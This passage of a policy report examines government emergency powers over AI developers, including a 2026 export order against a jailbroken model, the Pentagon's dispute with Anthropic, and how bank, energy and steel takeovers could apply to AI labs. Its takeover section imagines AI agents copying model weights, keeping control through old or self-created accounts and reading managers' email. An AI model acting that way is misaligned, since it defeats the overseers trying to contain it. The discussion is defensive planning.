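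It is also unclear what the "export" is. Hoefer explains in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) that export law was built around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another. When someone in Paris queries a model in California, the weights stay in California and only text crosses the border. The controlled item could be the weights, the act of answering or the capability itself. In a 2009 advisory opinion, the Commerce Department said that providing computing capacity over the internet was not in itself subject to the export regulations. Anthropic could have argued that it was providing a similar service, but it does not appear to have challenged the order in court.

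If Axios's sources are right that officials demanded a complete takedown, the officials may have wanted a worldwide shutdown from the start. Export controls don't generally apply to Americans at home, but the company couldn't apply the order only to foreigners, so Americans lost access too. Nobody has shown that officials planned this. A statute that explicitly allowed them to suspend a model would at least require them to justify the suspension itself.

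### The disputed reasons

Anthropic believes the Amazon report prompted the order. The company says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. According to Hoefer, at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research rather than a jailbreak. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* reports that several cyber security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order.

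These points weaken the case for the order but do not defeat it. Anthropic ran the comparisons itself, and they show only that other models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards. An official who saw one safeguard fail might reasonably have worried that users could reach that greater capability too, although Anthropic says the technique did not expose it.

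Another explanation is that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. Hoefer notes that this explanation comes from a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised it.

The two explanations call for different orders. Barring foreigners would be a poor response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use it just as well. A nationality rule would be more understandable if a Chinese group had gained access, but the order would still be far too broad, since it also shut out British banks and Anthropic's foreign engineers. At the end of June, Axios reported that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concerns, particularly about access by foreign nationals. Foreigners regained access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

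### The Pentagon dispute

When the letter arrived, Anthropic was already fighting the administration in two courts. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 pm on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern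 District of California, 2026) sets out these facts as undisputed.

A designation restricts what the Pentagon and its contractors can buy, but it doesn't direct the developer to do anything. The cases still show how judges treat an official's claim that national security requires something. Hegseth used two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

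In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memorandum, produced after two of the three actions it was defending. Before the ruling, the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude inside military systems. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

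The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, objected that the military needs certainty about a supplier it depends on. But Thayer (2026), writing for the institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result under the other statute. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design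 Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. He said the statute depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the statute before it didn't require a bad motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treated "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

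On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the D.C. ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

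### What *Youngstown* adds

Hegseth and the Commerce Department both claimed to act under statutes. A president might instead act against a developer without statutory authority. The leading case on such action is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Congress had considered giving presidents this kind of power in 1947 and decided against it. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no authority to take the mills.

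Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual test. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress has decided.

The June order had a stronger legal basis than Truman's, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the executive wide powers over exports. To win under *Youngstown*, Anthropic would have had to show that answering questions online falls outside that Act. Writing about the Pentagon dispute in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, Raul (2026) argues more broadly that how society governs frontier AI is a "major question", which the Constitution leaves to Congress. Raul signed a brief supporting Anthropic. Lin rejected Anthropic's separation-of-powers claim even though she ruled for the company on almost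 everything else, so such arguments are hard to win.

*Youngstown* may be more useful to someone drafting a law. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with section 8 as the only emergency power of its kind, a president who used export controls for the same purpose would be defying Congress, and Jackson thought presidential power was weakest in that situation. A president who took over an AI company without any statute would be in much the same position as Truman.

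### What five limits would have changed

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has proposed limits on the emergency powers that state governors might use against AI. An emergency declaration would need an objective trigger, based on a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. It would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers an official may use in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping, such as commandeering property. Cato points out that several states limited their governors' emergency powers only after the Covid-19 pandemic, when those powers had already been used and the argument had become partisan.

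Most of these proposals can be tested against the June case, although Cato did not write them for export orders. Court review and the safeguards in Anthropic's own framework can be tested against it too.

A statute can require **written reasons** for an order. Anthropic received a letter without specifics and says it was given only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, so it had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order. With written reasons, it would have known which weakness to fix and might have saved several days. The department would also have had to explain why the danger, if it was a jailbreak, called for a ban on foreigners.

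The Pentagon litigation shows that a duty to give reasons needs a penalty. Hegseth's department conceded in California that it had made procedural errors, and Lin held that they were not harmless. In Washington, the majority excused similar shortcomings on the ground that a proper process would not have changed the decision, according to the rehearing petition described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A statute could prevent that argument by making an order lapse if the official does not deliver written reasons within, say, 24 hours.

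**A technical finding from outside.** An independent team with access to Amazon's report could probably have repeated the main comparison in a day or two. By the evening of the order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that other models showed the same level of ability.

Choosing who should do it is harder. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and develops its own models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but CAISI's view would have been more useful if it had been published before 12 June. A small panel of experts with security clearance, appointed in advance for fixed terms, would have less of a stake in the dispute. The panel could determine whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new, but intelligence agencies would have to judge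 whether a Chinese group had gained access.

**Equal treatment.** The government stopped Fable 5 but left GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 running, although Anthropic says both had the capability that caused alarm. Hoefer distinguishes two standards the government could apply. Under the first, it acts only if a model gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere. Under the second, it can act against any model with a sensitive capability, however common that capability is. On Anthropic's evidence, the first standard would have let Fable 5 keep running. The second could apply to most leading models, including some that US officials can't switch off, such as the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

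The government also asked OpenAI to restrict a model, and in late June the company limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios. That request came before general release, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after its general release. Nothing published shows that the Pentagon dispute influenced the Commerce Department, but without published reasons, outsiders cannot rule it out. Hegseth had refused to withdraw the designation earlier in June, as Fortune (2026) reported, and a court later found that the administration had retaliated against Anthropic.

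A rule that officials must restrict every comparable model at once would be dangerous, because they would have to test all of those models before restricting any. A better rule would let them restrict one model first, then require them within a week to name the comparable models and explain any difference in treatment.

**Fast court review.** The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional or exceeded the statute, but not that the department had acted without good reason, which was one of the grounds on which it won in California.

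Even with full review, speed would have been a problem. In the Pentagon dispute, the California court scheduled a hearing for 24 March, 15 days after Anthropic sued. If Anthropic had sued over the June order on Monday 15 June, the same timetable would have put the first hearing on 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls. The D.C. Circuit took 28 days to rule on Anthropic's emergency motion and 200 days to decide the case, even on an expedited schedule. A statute needs to set a deadline for the judge as well as the official. It should also specify how much evidence the government needs, or a court may defer to the government, as the D.C. Circuit did in April.

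The table shows when an order issued on the evening of 12 June would automatically expire under four different time limits. Pennsylvania's limit, which voters adopted in 2021, applies to declarations by its governor.

| Time limit | When the order would have lapsed | How the government could have extended it |
|---|---|---|
| ARI's plan: 72 hours | 15 June | By asking a court |
| Cato Institute's example: 14 days | 26 June | By winning a vote in the legislature |
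| Pennsylvania's rule: 21 days | 3 July | By winning a vote in the legislature |
| FRONTIER Act: 45 days | 27 July | By issuing a final order with findings |

Only the first two would have ended the order before the government did, and the 14-day limit would have ended it just four days earlier. An expiry date could still have changed the negotiations. Anthropic had no public end date to rely on, so it had a strong reason to accept whatever commitments would bring the model back. Those commitments may well be sensible, but other developers did not have to make them. With a short limit, however, a developer with a real problem might wait for the order to lapse instead of fixing it.

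### When officials need secrecy or speed

Sometimes the government has good grounds for not publishing its reasons. A precise description of a working jailbreak would help anyone who wanted to use it. If intelligence agencies knew that a Chinese group was using Mythos, explaining how they knew might help the group avoid detection.

Neither problem prevents the government from giving the company its reasons in private. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. At least some of its staff should therefore have been able to see classified evidence. American law already has a model for cases where the company can't see all the evidence. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company, which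 a presidential order had forced to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon, was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence. A judge could examine the classified evidence in private, and the public could learn at once which law the government had used and the general kind of danger it feared.

The case for speed is stronger. Hoefer observes that a government cannot take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. Suppose a jailbreak lets an attacker find 20 serious software flaws a day. If officials spend five days confirming the jailbreak, the attacker has 100 flaws and still knows them after the model is switched off. The software's owners might need weeks to fix them all. If someone is copying a model's weights, even an hour's delay could let them finish.

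A statute can allow for this by letting the order take effect first and counting the other deadlines from then. The department could have suspended Fable 5 on the evening of Friday 12 June, given Anthropic written reasons by the next evening and obtained an outside technical finding by 19 June. If the finding had favoured Anthropic, its customers would have had the model back more than a week earlier. They would still have lost a week's service, and legislators would have to decide in the statute whether anyone should compensate them. If the finding had favoured the government, Anthropic could no longer have called the order a misunderstanding.

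## Taking control of an organisation, running it and handing it back

An order to a developer can fail because its managers refuse to obey, or because they have lost control of their systems and can't. The state can then ask a court to enforce the order, or it can put somebody else in charge. None of the laws described so far lets a government put somebody else in charge of a whole AI developer, so anyone drafting such a law has to borrow from takeovers of banks, energy companies, factories and public bodies. The table compares six cases, not all of which are full takeovers.

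| Legal form | Case | What the state controls | What happens to the owner | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receivership | A failed US bank | The whole bank | Loses control and usually the whole investment | A weekend to sell the bank; often years to settle claims |
| Conservatorship | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Both companies | Keeps the shares but loses control | Since September 2008 |
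| Special administration | Bulb Energy | The whole company | Loses the business | 13 months until the sale |
| Trustee for the shares | Rosneft Deutschland | The votes attached to the shares | Keeps the shares but can't vote them | Since September 2022, six months at a time |
| Control over decisions | Nexperia | A veto over major decisions | Keeps the company, subject to the veto | Seven weeks |
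| Direction of a plant | British Steel | How the company uses its plant | Keeps the shares, until nationalisation | 15 months |

### Closing a bank over a weekend

In a receivership, an appointee takes charge of a failed organisation, sells what it can and pays the creditors. When an American bank fails, the authority that chartered it closes it and usually appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. According to the FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*, the agency then holds all the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers.

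The FDIC does much of its work before a failing bank closes. If a bank is running out of capital, the agency generally has up to 90 days to prepare. *The Resolutions Process*, an older FDIC handbook, describes a team of 5 to 15 specialists who visit the bank, value its assets and plan the closing. Other banks study the records in a confidential online data room and submit sealed bids, ideally a week or two before the closing date. The FDIC must choose the option that costs its insurance fund least.

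The handbooks give the order of the steps rather than the hours, but a typical closing of a small bank goes roughly like this:

- **Friday, about 6 pm:** the branches have shut for the day. An official from the chartering authority gives the directors the closing order. FDIC staff enter the branches, take custody of the premises, records and cash, and put up public notices.
- **Friday evening:** the FDIC tells the employees what has happened and asks many of them to work through the weekend. It also notifies the other banks that handle payments for the failed one.
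- **Saturday:** staff record every transaction up to the closing and balance the accounts. They divide the books into what the buyer is taking and what the receiver will keep.
- **Sunday:** the buyer's staff check the computer systems, brief the employees and change the signs.
- **Monday, about 9 am:** the branches open as part of the buying bank.

The receiver can cancel burdensome contracts, usually within 180 days, and have lawsuits paused for up to 90 days. Courts can review its decisions only in limited circumstances. Shareholders are paid only after depositors and all other creditors.

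This all depends on having a buyer. Silicon Valley Bank failed too fast for the FDIC to find one, so the agency ran a temporary "bridge bank" for two weeks before selling it. The agency prefers not to run banks or manage their assets for long. During the crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s, it kept and managed a large share of failed banks' assets, which was costly and complicated, according to the FDIC's *Bank Resolutions and Receiverships*. It has since tried to sell failed banks' assets promptly.

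When the state sells a bank it has taken over, the buyer already knows how to run a bank, and the deposits and loans don't become more dangerous by changing owner. An AI developer's rivals could probably run its models too, but if the state took over the developer because a model was dangerous, selling the model would only move the danger to another company.

### Keeping a company going: Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and Bulb

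A conservator tries to keep a company working rather than wind it up. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from American lenders and guarantee investors against losses on them. In September 2008, during the housing crash, their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, put them into conservatorship. Both companies met their legal capital requirements on paper, but investors doubted that they would survive. Their boards consented, and under a law Congress had passed that summer, consent was sufficient grounds for conservatorship. The agency replaced both chief executives and took over the directors' powers.

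The Treasury promised the companies money in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares for almost nothing. The companies drew about $191 billion. In 2012 the agency and the Treasury changed the terms so that nearly all the companies' profits went to the Treasury, which has received about $300 billion in dividends. Shareholders sued, and in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021) the Supreme Court held that the agency, as conservator, could agree to this because the statute let it act in its own interests and the public's, even at the shareholders' expense.

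The regulator described the conservatorship as temporary, but the law set no deadline, and both companies were still in it at the start of 2026. For years, the government department with the most influence over their release also collected their profits. A drafter can avoid this conflict of interest by barring the state from profiting from a company it controls.

Bulb's special administration ended much more cleanly. Special administration is a British form of insolvency for companies that provide an essential service. Special administrators must put continued supply first, whereas ordinary administrators work mainly for the creditors. Bulb, which sold gas and electricity to about 1.5 million households, failed in November 2021, when wholesale prices had risen far above what it could charge. The law required the administrators to keep supplying energy at the lowest reasonable cost until a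 rescue or transfer of the business made the administration unnecessary. In December 2022 they transferred the customers to Octopus Energy.

In November 2022 the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, estimated that this would cost £6.5 billion. By March 2023 the official estimate had fallen to £246 million, mainly because energy prices fell. That figure assumed Octopus would repay what it owed, and Octopus announced in 2024 that it had. The Treasury had not let the administrators buy energy in advance, as a normal supplier would, so the public carried the risk of price changes. Someone appointed to run an AI developer would face a similar problem, because developers often commit to buying computing power years ahead.

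### Controlling a solvent company: Rosneft Deutschland and Nexperia

In September 2022 the German government made its energy regulator, the Federal Network Agency, trustee of the shares in two subsidiaries of the Russian oil company Rosneft. The subsidiaries held stakes in three refineries, including a majority of the one at Schwedt, which supplies much of Berlin's fuel. They were solvent, but banks, insurers and suppliers were pulling out because of the Russian owner, and the government feared that the refineries would stop operating. Rosneft still owned the shares, but the trustee could vote them and could replace or instruct the managers.

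Each order lasts no more than six months. A federal court upheld the first one in March 2023. The time limit forced ministers to reconsider regularly, but they kept renewing the order through 2025 because they would not return the refineries to Rosneft's control and Rosneft had not sold them.

The Dutch government used a lighter form of control on Nexperia, a profitable maker of simple chips for cars and other products. Nexperia is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law on the availability of goods for the first time. For up to a year, he could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's chip supply, such as moving Nexperia's technology abroad. The managers kept running daily production. Separately, at the request of Nexperia's own executives, a court suspended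 the chief executive and put nearly all the shares under independent management.

On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finishes most of the company's chips, and carmakers began to run short of them. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, after talks with China, but the court's measures stayed in place.

A veto of this kind would be useful against an AI developer that seemed about to move its model weights out of the country, but it would do little about a dangerous model already running at home. The Nexperia case also shows that a government needs to work out beforehand who could retaliate, because AI developers rely on chips from Taiwan and on customers, data centres and investors in many countries.

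### British Steel: from directions to ownership

British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe has the last two working blast furnaces in the United Kingdom. In March 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, turned down £500 million in government support, said the business was losing £700,000 a day and announced plans to close the furnaces. A blast furnace is difficult and expensive to restart once it cools. At the end of the month, officials learned that orders of raw materials were being cancelled or diverted, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026).

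The UK Parliament met on Saturday 12 April 2025 and passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* in one day. Section 2 applies if a steel company has stopped using certain assets in England, or might stop, and the Secretary of State thinks their continued use is in the public interest. The Secretary of State can then order the company to sign contracts, appoint officers, make payments or use its management powers in a particular way. Disobeying without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

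Section 3 applies if the minister thinks that the company has disobeyed a direction or might do so. The minister may then do anything that the company could do to keep the assets in safe use, including entering by force, hiring staff and exercising any function of management. The minister can take over without asking a court. The state can recover its expenses from the company or from others in the same corporate group. The Act has no expiry date.

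Officials and advisers from the accounting firm EY arrived on the day the Act passed. Jingye's representatives lost access to the premises and the company's accounts. Two days later British Steel appointed an interim chief executive. By 25 April the plant was one day away from reaching its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, but it got new supplies and both furnaces kept running. The government had issued 17 instructions by the end of January 2026. Formally, the government was directing a company that remained in charge of itself, but Jingye had effectively lost control because it couldn't enter the premises or see the accounts.

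The government had no budget for this, and the Treasury approved each payment separately. The National Audit Office reported that the business department had spent £377 million by the end of January 2026, or about £1.3 million a day. That is nearly twice the daily loss Jingye had reported, though cash spent and losses are different measures. Production was below target almost every week, partly because the equipment was old and poorly maintained. The auditors thought the company was unlikely to be able to repay the money.

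By May 2026 the government considered the 2025 Act an unsustainable temporary measure, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. The government had failed to reach a deal with Jingye. A second Act, which became law on 15 July, let ministers transfer the shares or property of steel businesses into public ownership, as reported in AJ Bell's *British Steel could be nationalised within days; royal assent granted* (2026). Ministers took over British Steel the next day. A minister apologised because the regulations had taken effect before Parliament saw them, according to Hansard's *British Steel* (2026), the official record of the debate.

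The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee later accepted that the 2025 intervention in British Steel had given workers and customers more time. But it found no credible plan for the company to cover its own costs, according to Taylor in *UK Government has no credible plan for British Steel future, MPs say*. By then the government had spent £555 million.

The government's orders could keep the furnaces hot but could not make the owner want to run them. Once the government had excluded Jingye and failed to agree a commercial deal, it had to fund the plant indefinitely, let it close or buy it. An emergency takeover of an AI developer could leave a government with the same choices if nobody decides at the start what will happen to the company afterwards.

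### How well takeovers have worked

The best measurements of takeovers' effects come from American schools. In *Evaluating Education Governance* (2022), Beth Schueler and Joshua Bleiberg studied 35 school districts that state governments took over between 2011 and 2016. They compared changes in test scores there with changes in districts that kept their own boards. They found no academic benefit on average. English scores fell in the early years, and the longer-term effects were less clear. Results varied widely between districts, and takeovers worked least well where scores had started higher.

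Some takeovers have succeeded. Massachusetts voted to put Lawrence's schools into receivership in late 2011 and appointed the receiver in January 2012. Schueler, Joshua Goodman and David Deming found large gains in mathematics and smaller ones in reading within two years. Small-group teaching during school holidays seems to explain much of the improvement. The receiver's legal powers may have made such changes easier, but the people in charge still had to know which changes to make.

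The evidence on English local councils is much weaker. Ministers can send commissioners to take over some or all of a failing council's functions. The government's review, *Addressing Cultural and Governance Failings in Local Authorities* (2020), draws lessons from several of these interventions. It does not compare the councils with similar ones where ministers did not intervene, so it can't show how much the commissioners achieved.

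Rotherham is one of the more encouraging cases. Commissioners took over the council's executive functions in February 2015, after it had failed to protect children from sexual exploitation. They handed services back in stages as each improved, and the intervention ended in 2019. Inspectors rated the council's children's services inadequate in 2014 and good in early 2018. New managers and more money also contributed to this improvement, and nobody can say what would have happened without the commissioners.

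Flint, Michigan, shows how much harm an appointee can do. From late 2011 to April 2015, emergency managers appointed by the state ran the city in place of its elected mayor and council, mainly to repair its finances. In April 2014 the city began drawing its drinking water from the Flint River to save money. It did not treat the water to prevent corrosion, and lead from old pipes leached into people's tap water. An outbreak of Legionnaires' disease during the same period killed at least 12 people. In March 2015 the council voted 7–1 to return to Detroit's water system, but the emergency manager refused. The city switched back that October.

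The governor's task force on the Flint water crisis held the state government mainly responsible. Flint's managers had a mandate to cut costs and could overrule local people who objected. The state appointed the managers and also regulated the water, so there was little independent supervision. An appointee at an AI developer could make the opposite mistake, for example by cutting off a hospital's software to remove a small risk from a model. The appointee should answer for harm to customers as well as for the danger that prompted the takeover, and should report to someone other than the official who ordered it.

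Schools and councils are very different from AI laboratories, so these results are only a rough guide. But the finding about higher-scoring districts suggests that new management helps less where an organisation already performs well, and most AI developers are very good at their ordinary work. An appointee should therefore change whatever caused the danger and leave most of the rest alone.

### The first hours at an AI developer

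A bank's receiver takes custody of the building, the cash and the records. The equivalents at an AI developer are mostly digital, so someone can copy or delete them remotely.

| What to secure | What could go wrong | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | An employee, thief or AI agent copies them | Block large transfers out of the network; require two people to approve access |
| Credentials | Former managers or agents keep control through old accounts | Take over the top-level accounts; replace passwords and digital keys |
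| Computing contracts | The cloud provider cuts off the company after a change of control or a missed payment | Guarantee the bills; suspend clauses that allow the provider to leave |
| Key staff | The few people who understand a system resign | Confirm their pay and legal protection the same day |

Officials have to secure the weights first because they can be copied quickly. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second could move in about 27 minutes. Officials therefore have to block transfers before anyone announces the takeover. If agents inside the company are part of the danger, officials should not plan the takeover with its managers by email, because the agents may be able to read it.

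Replacing every credential at once could lock out an intruder but also break the service for thousands of customers. The appointee could begin with the accounts that control the weights and the training systems, then move on to the rest. Someone also has to look for unlisted accounts, including any that AI agents have created for themselves.

Computing power would be a large expense during a takeover. At $2 an hour each, 500,000 chips would cost $24 million a day, or about $2.2 billion over 90 days. Sales would cover part of this if the company's products stayed on the market, but switching off its main model would remove most of that income. A takeover law therefore needs to provide a source of money, or officials will have to ask for each payment separately, as they did for British Steel.

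Developers could prepare for a takeover. Large American banks have to write plans for their own failure. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) reports that in 2025 the FDIC changed its requirements for some of these plans to concentrate on what it would need to sell a bank over a weekend or run it briefly. An AI developer's plan could list its top-level accounts, copies of weights, computing contracts and essential employees. The plan would be very useful to a thief, so the regulator might inspect it at the company rather than keep a copy.

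### Who would run it, and what if staff leave

A civil servant put in charge of an AI developer would have the authority but probably not the expertise. Accounting firms know how to take over a company quickly but have never had to contain a dangerous AI model. A rival developer has the right engineers, but would learn its competitor's secrets and might benefit from the company's decline. The most practical choice is probably an experienced outside manager, with a technical deputy from inside the company who had no part in causing the danger.

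They would need a team. An FDIC manual lists separate roles for the closing manager, investigators, payroll and computer systems, among many others. The agency has also rehearsed the failure of large banks. A government that wanted to be able to take over an AI developer would need a similar team that had security clearances and some practice before the emergency. The FDIC learned not to hire permanent staff for temporary work, so many of the team's members could be engineers with other jobs who had agreed to be on call.

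Nobody can force the company's employees to stay. jhallard, who says he spent several years on the technical side of a leading AI company, thinks this is the main weakness of any takeover, as he writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* He argues that a handful of researchers make the difference between a leading laboratory and an ordinary one, and that much of what they know is not written down. Many are already rich, and California generally does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. In his imagined example, the government forces a company to remove a model's restrictions. The work takes twice as long as usual, and senior alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, are among the first to leave.

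This is a thought experiment by someone who sympathises with the researchers, but the mechanism is plausible. It matters most if the government wants the company to keep producing the world's best models. A government that only wants to lock up one model and keep the older ones running needs far fewer people, with different skills, mainly in security and operations. Losing the alignment researchers would still be serious, because they may be the only people who can work out why the model misbehaved.

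Employees may be more willing to stay if they agree that the danger is real, so the appointee could show them the evidence. The appointee could also promise not to use their work for other purposes and offer a bonus to anyone who stays for 90 days. Legal protection would help too. Under the British steel Act, nobody can sue a person for doing what a direction required. An engineer who helped an appointee shut down a valuable model would want the same protection from shareholders.

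The staff's bargaining power may also shrink. As jhallard points out, developers are trying to automate much of their own research. A company that depended on 15 executives and many AI agents would be easier to take over than one that depended on 200 researchers. But the appointee would then have to rely on the company's AI systems to run it, possibly including the system that caused the takeover.

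### When the company is solvent but dangerous

Receivership and special administration usually begin when a company can't pay its debts. Insolvency makes several hard questions easier. It gives a court or regulator a fairly clear reason to act. The shares are worth little or nothing, so the owners have little to claim. The appointee also knows when the job is over, because the business has recovered, been sold or closed.

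A dangerous AI developer might make large profits and pay every creditor but still be unable to control its agents. There would be no agreed sign that it had failed, and paying its debts would not remove the danger. Its shareholders could lose hundreds of billions of dollars.

Some existing laws apply to solvent companies. The German and Dutch laws and the British steel Act allow intervention to protect supply rather than to deal with debt. American banking law is an especially useful model. According to the FDIC handbook, the agency can close a bank for operating in an unsafe or unsound manner, deliberately violating a cease-and-desist order, or concealing records. An AI law could use the second and third grounds almost unchanged. The first would be harder to adopt, because bank examiners have applied the "unsafe or unsound" standard for decades and nobody has comparable experience with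 AI.

Since a takeover does more damage than a direction, the law should normally require officials to try a direction first. They could skip that step if the managers had lost control of the systems, or if a warning would give someone time to copy the weights. In either case, a judge should confirm the takeover within days.

### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, which normally means the market value. The government can owe compensation even if it gives the property back. During the Second World War, it seized a coal mine to prevent a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court made the government pay for operating losses that resulted from its control of the mine.

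Shareholders of seized banks have generally lost such cases. Federal courts have reasoned that bank investors know that the government regulates banks heavily and may seize one that breaks the rules. People who invested in AI developers before a takeover law existed could not have expected a seizure, so the first cases would be less predictable.

The amounts could be very large. If a developer is worth $500 billion and investors expect a return of 8% a year, the return for 90 days would be almost $10 billion, not counting losses from customers who left for good. Buying the company would cost $500 billion, or less if the danger had reduced its value.

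The most important choice in the valuation is whether to count that reduction. When Britain nationalised the failed bank Northern Rock in 2008, it told the valuer to assume that the bank was getting no government support. On that assumption the shares were worth nothing, and the European Court of Human Rights later rejected the shareholders' complaint. An AI law could require the valuer to assume that the company must obey every lawful safety order. Shareholders would then get no compensation for profits from a model that nobody could lawfully have sold.

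British Steel's valuation may depend on similar questions. The minister told the Commons in July that an independent valuer would decide what Jingye was owed, and that it "could be nil". Parliament had amended the law so that the valuation accounts for environmental and safety liabilities, according to Hansard's *Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Bill*. Jingye called the offer "virtually zero" and said it had begun consultations under an investment treaty, according to *China's Jingye Group demands full compensation from UK over British Steel nationalization* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Foreign investors in an AI developer might also have treaty claims, so a national law can't settle every question of compensation.

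The fairest rule for a temporary takeover would probably be for the state to compensate the company only for harm the state itself caused. If an independent review found that officials had been wrong about the danger, the company should recover its lost income. If they had been right, it should recover only losses from the appointee's mistakes, such as an unnecessary shutdown of a safe product. The money should come from a central fund rather than the agency's own budget, because officials who knew that an error could cost their agency $10 billion might hesitate in a real emergency.

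### The test for handing it back

The appointee needs to know from the first day what would end the takeover. The law set this out for Bulb's administrators but not for the officials at British Steel. Rotherham's commissioners returned services to the council one group at a time, which let them see how it coped before they returned the next.

For an AI developer, the test could have four parts:

- The danger named in the takeover order has gone, or the model that caused it is securely locked away.
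- Outside testers have tried to reproduce the problem and failed.
- The company has managers who can carry out safety orders and have agreed to do so.
- The company has run its own systems for a trial period, perhaps 60 days, while the appointee watched but gave no instructions.

The appointee could return the ordinary business quickly, including customer accounts and older models, and keep control of the dangerous model for longer. A court could renew the takeover every 90 days on fresh evidence. After a year, it should end unless the legislature votes to continue it. Without this requirement, an appointee might stay for as long as the conservator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which took control in 2008 and still had it 15 years later.

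The law also has to specify what happens if the company never passes. The state could sell the safe parts and either keep the dangerous weights locked up or destroy them once investigators had finished. It could also let the owners close the company, but it should not be able to keep the company by default.

During the takeover, the appointee should not be allowed to remove a model's safeguards, train a more powerful model or give the weights to another agency. Otherwise a government that disliked a developer's restrictions, as the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's, could use a safety emergency to remove them.

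### The argument over nationalisation

Nationalisation makes the state the owner, with no duty to give the company back. Supporters argue that a technology that could endanger everyone should not belong to companies racing each other for profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private laboratories can't protect their model weights from foreign intelligence services, and that the US government will end up running the most advanced work. Public ownership would also give taxpayers a share of the profits, and could slow the race if the state owned all the leading developers.

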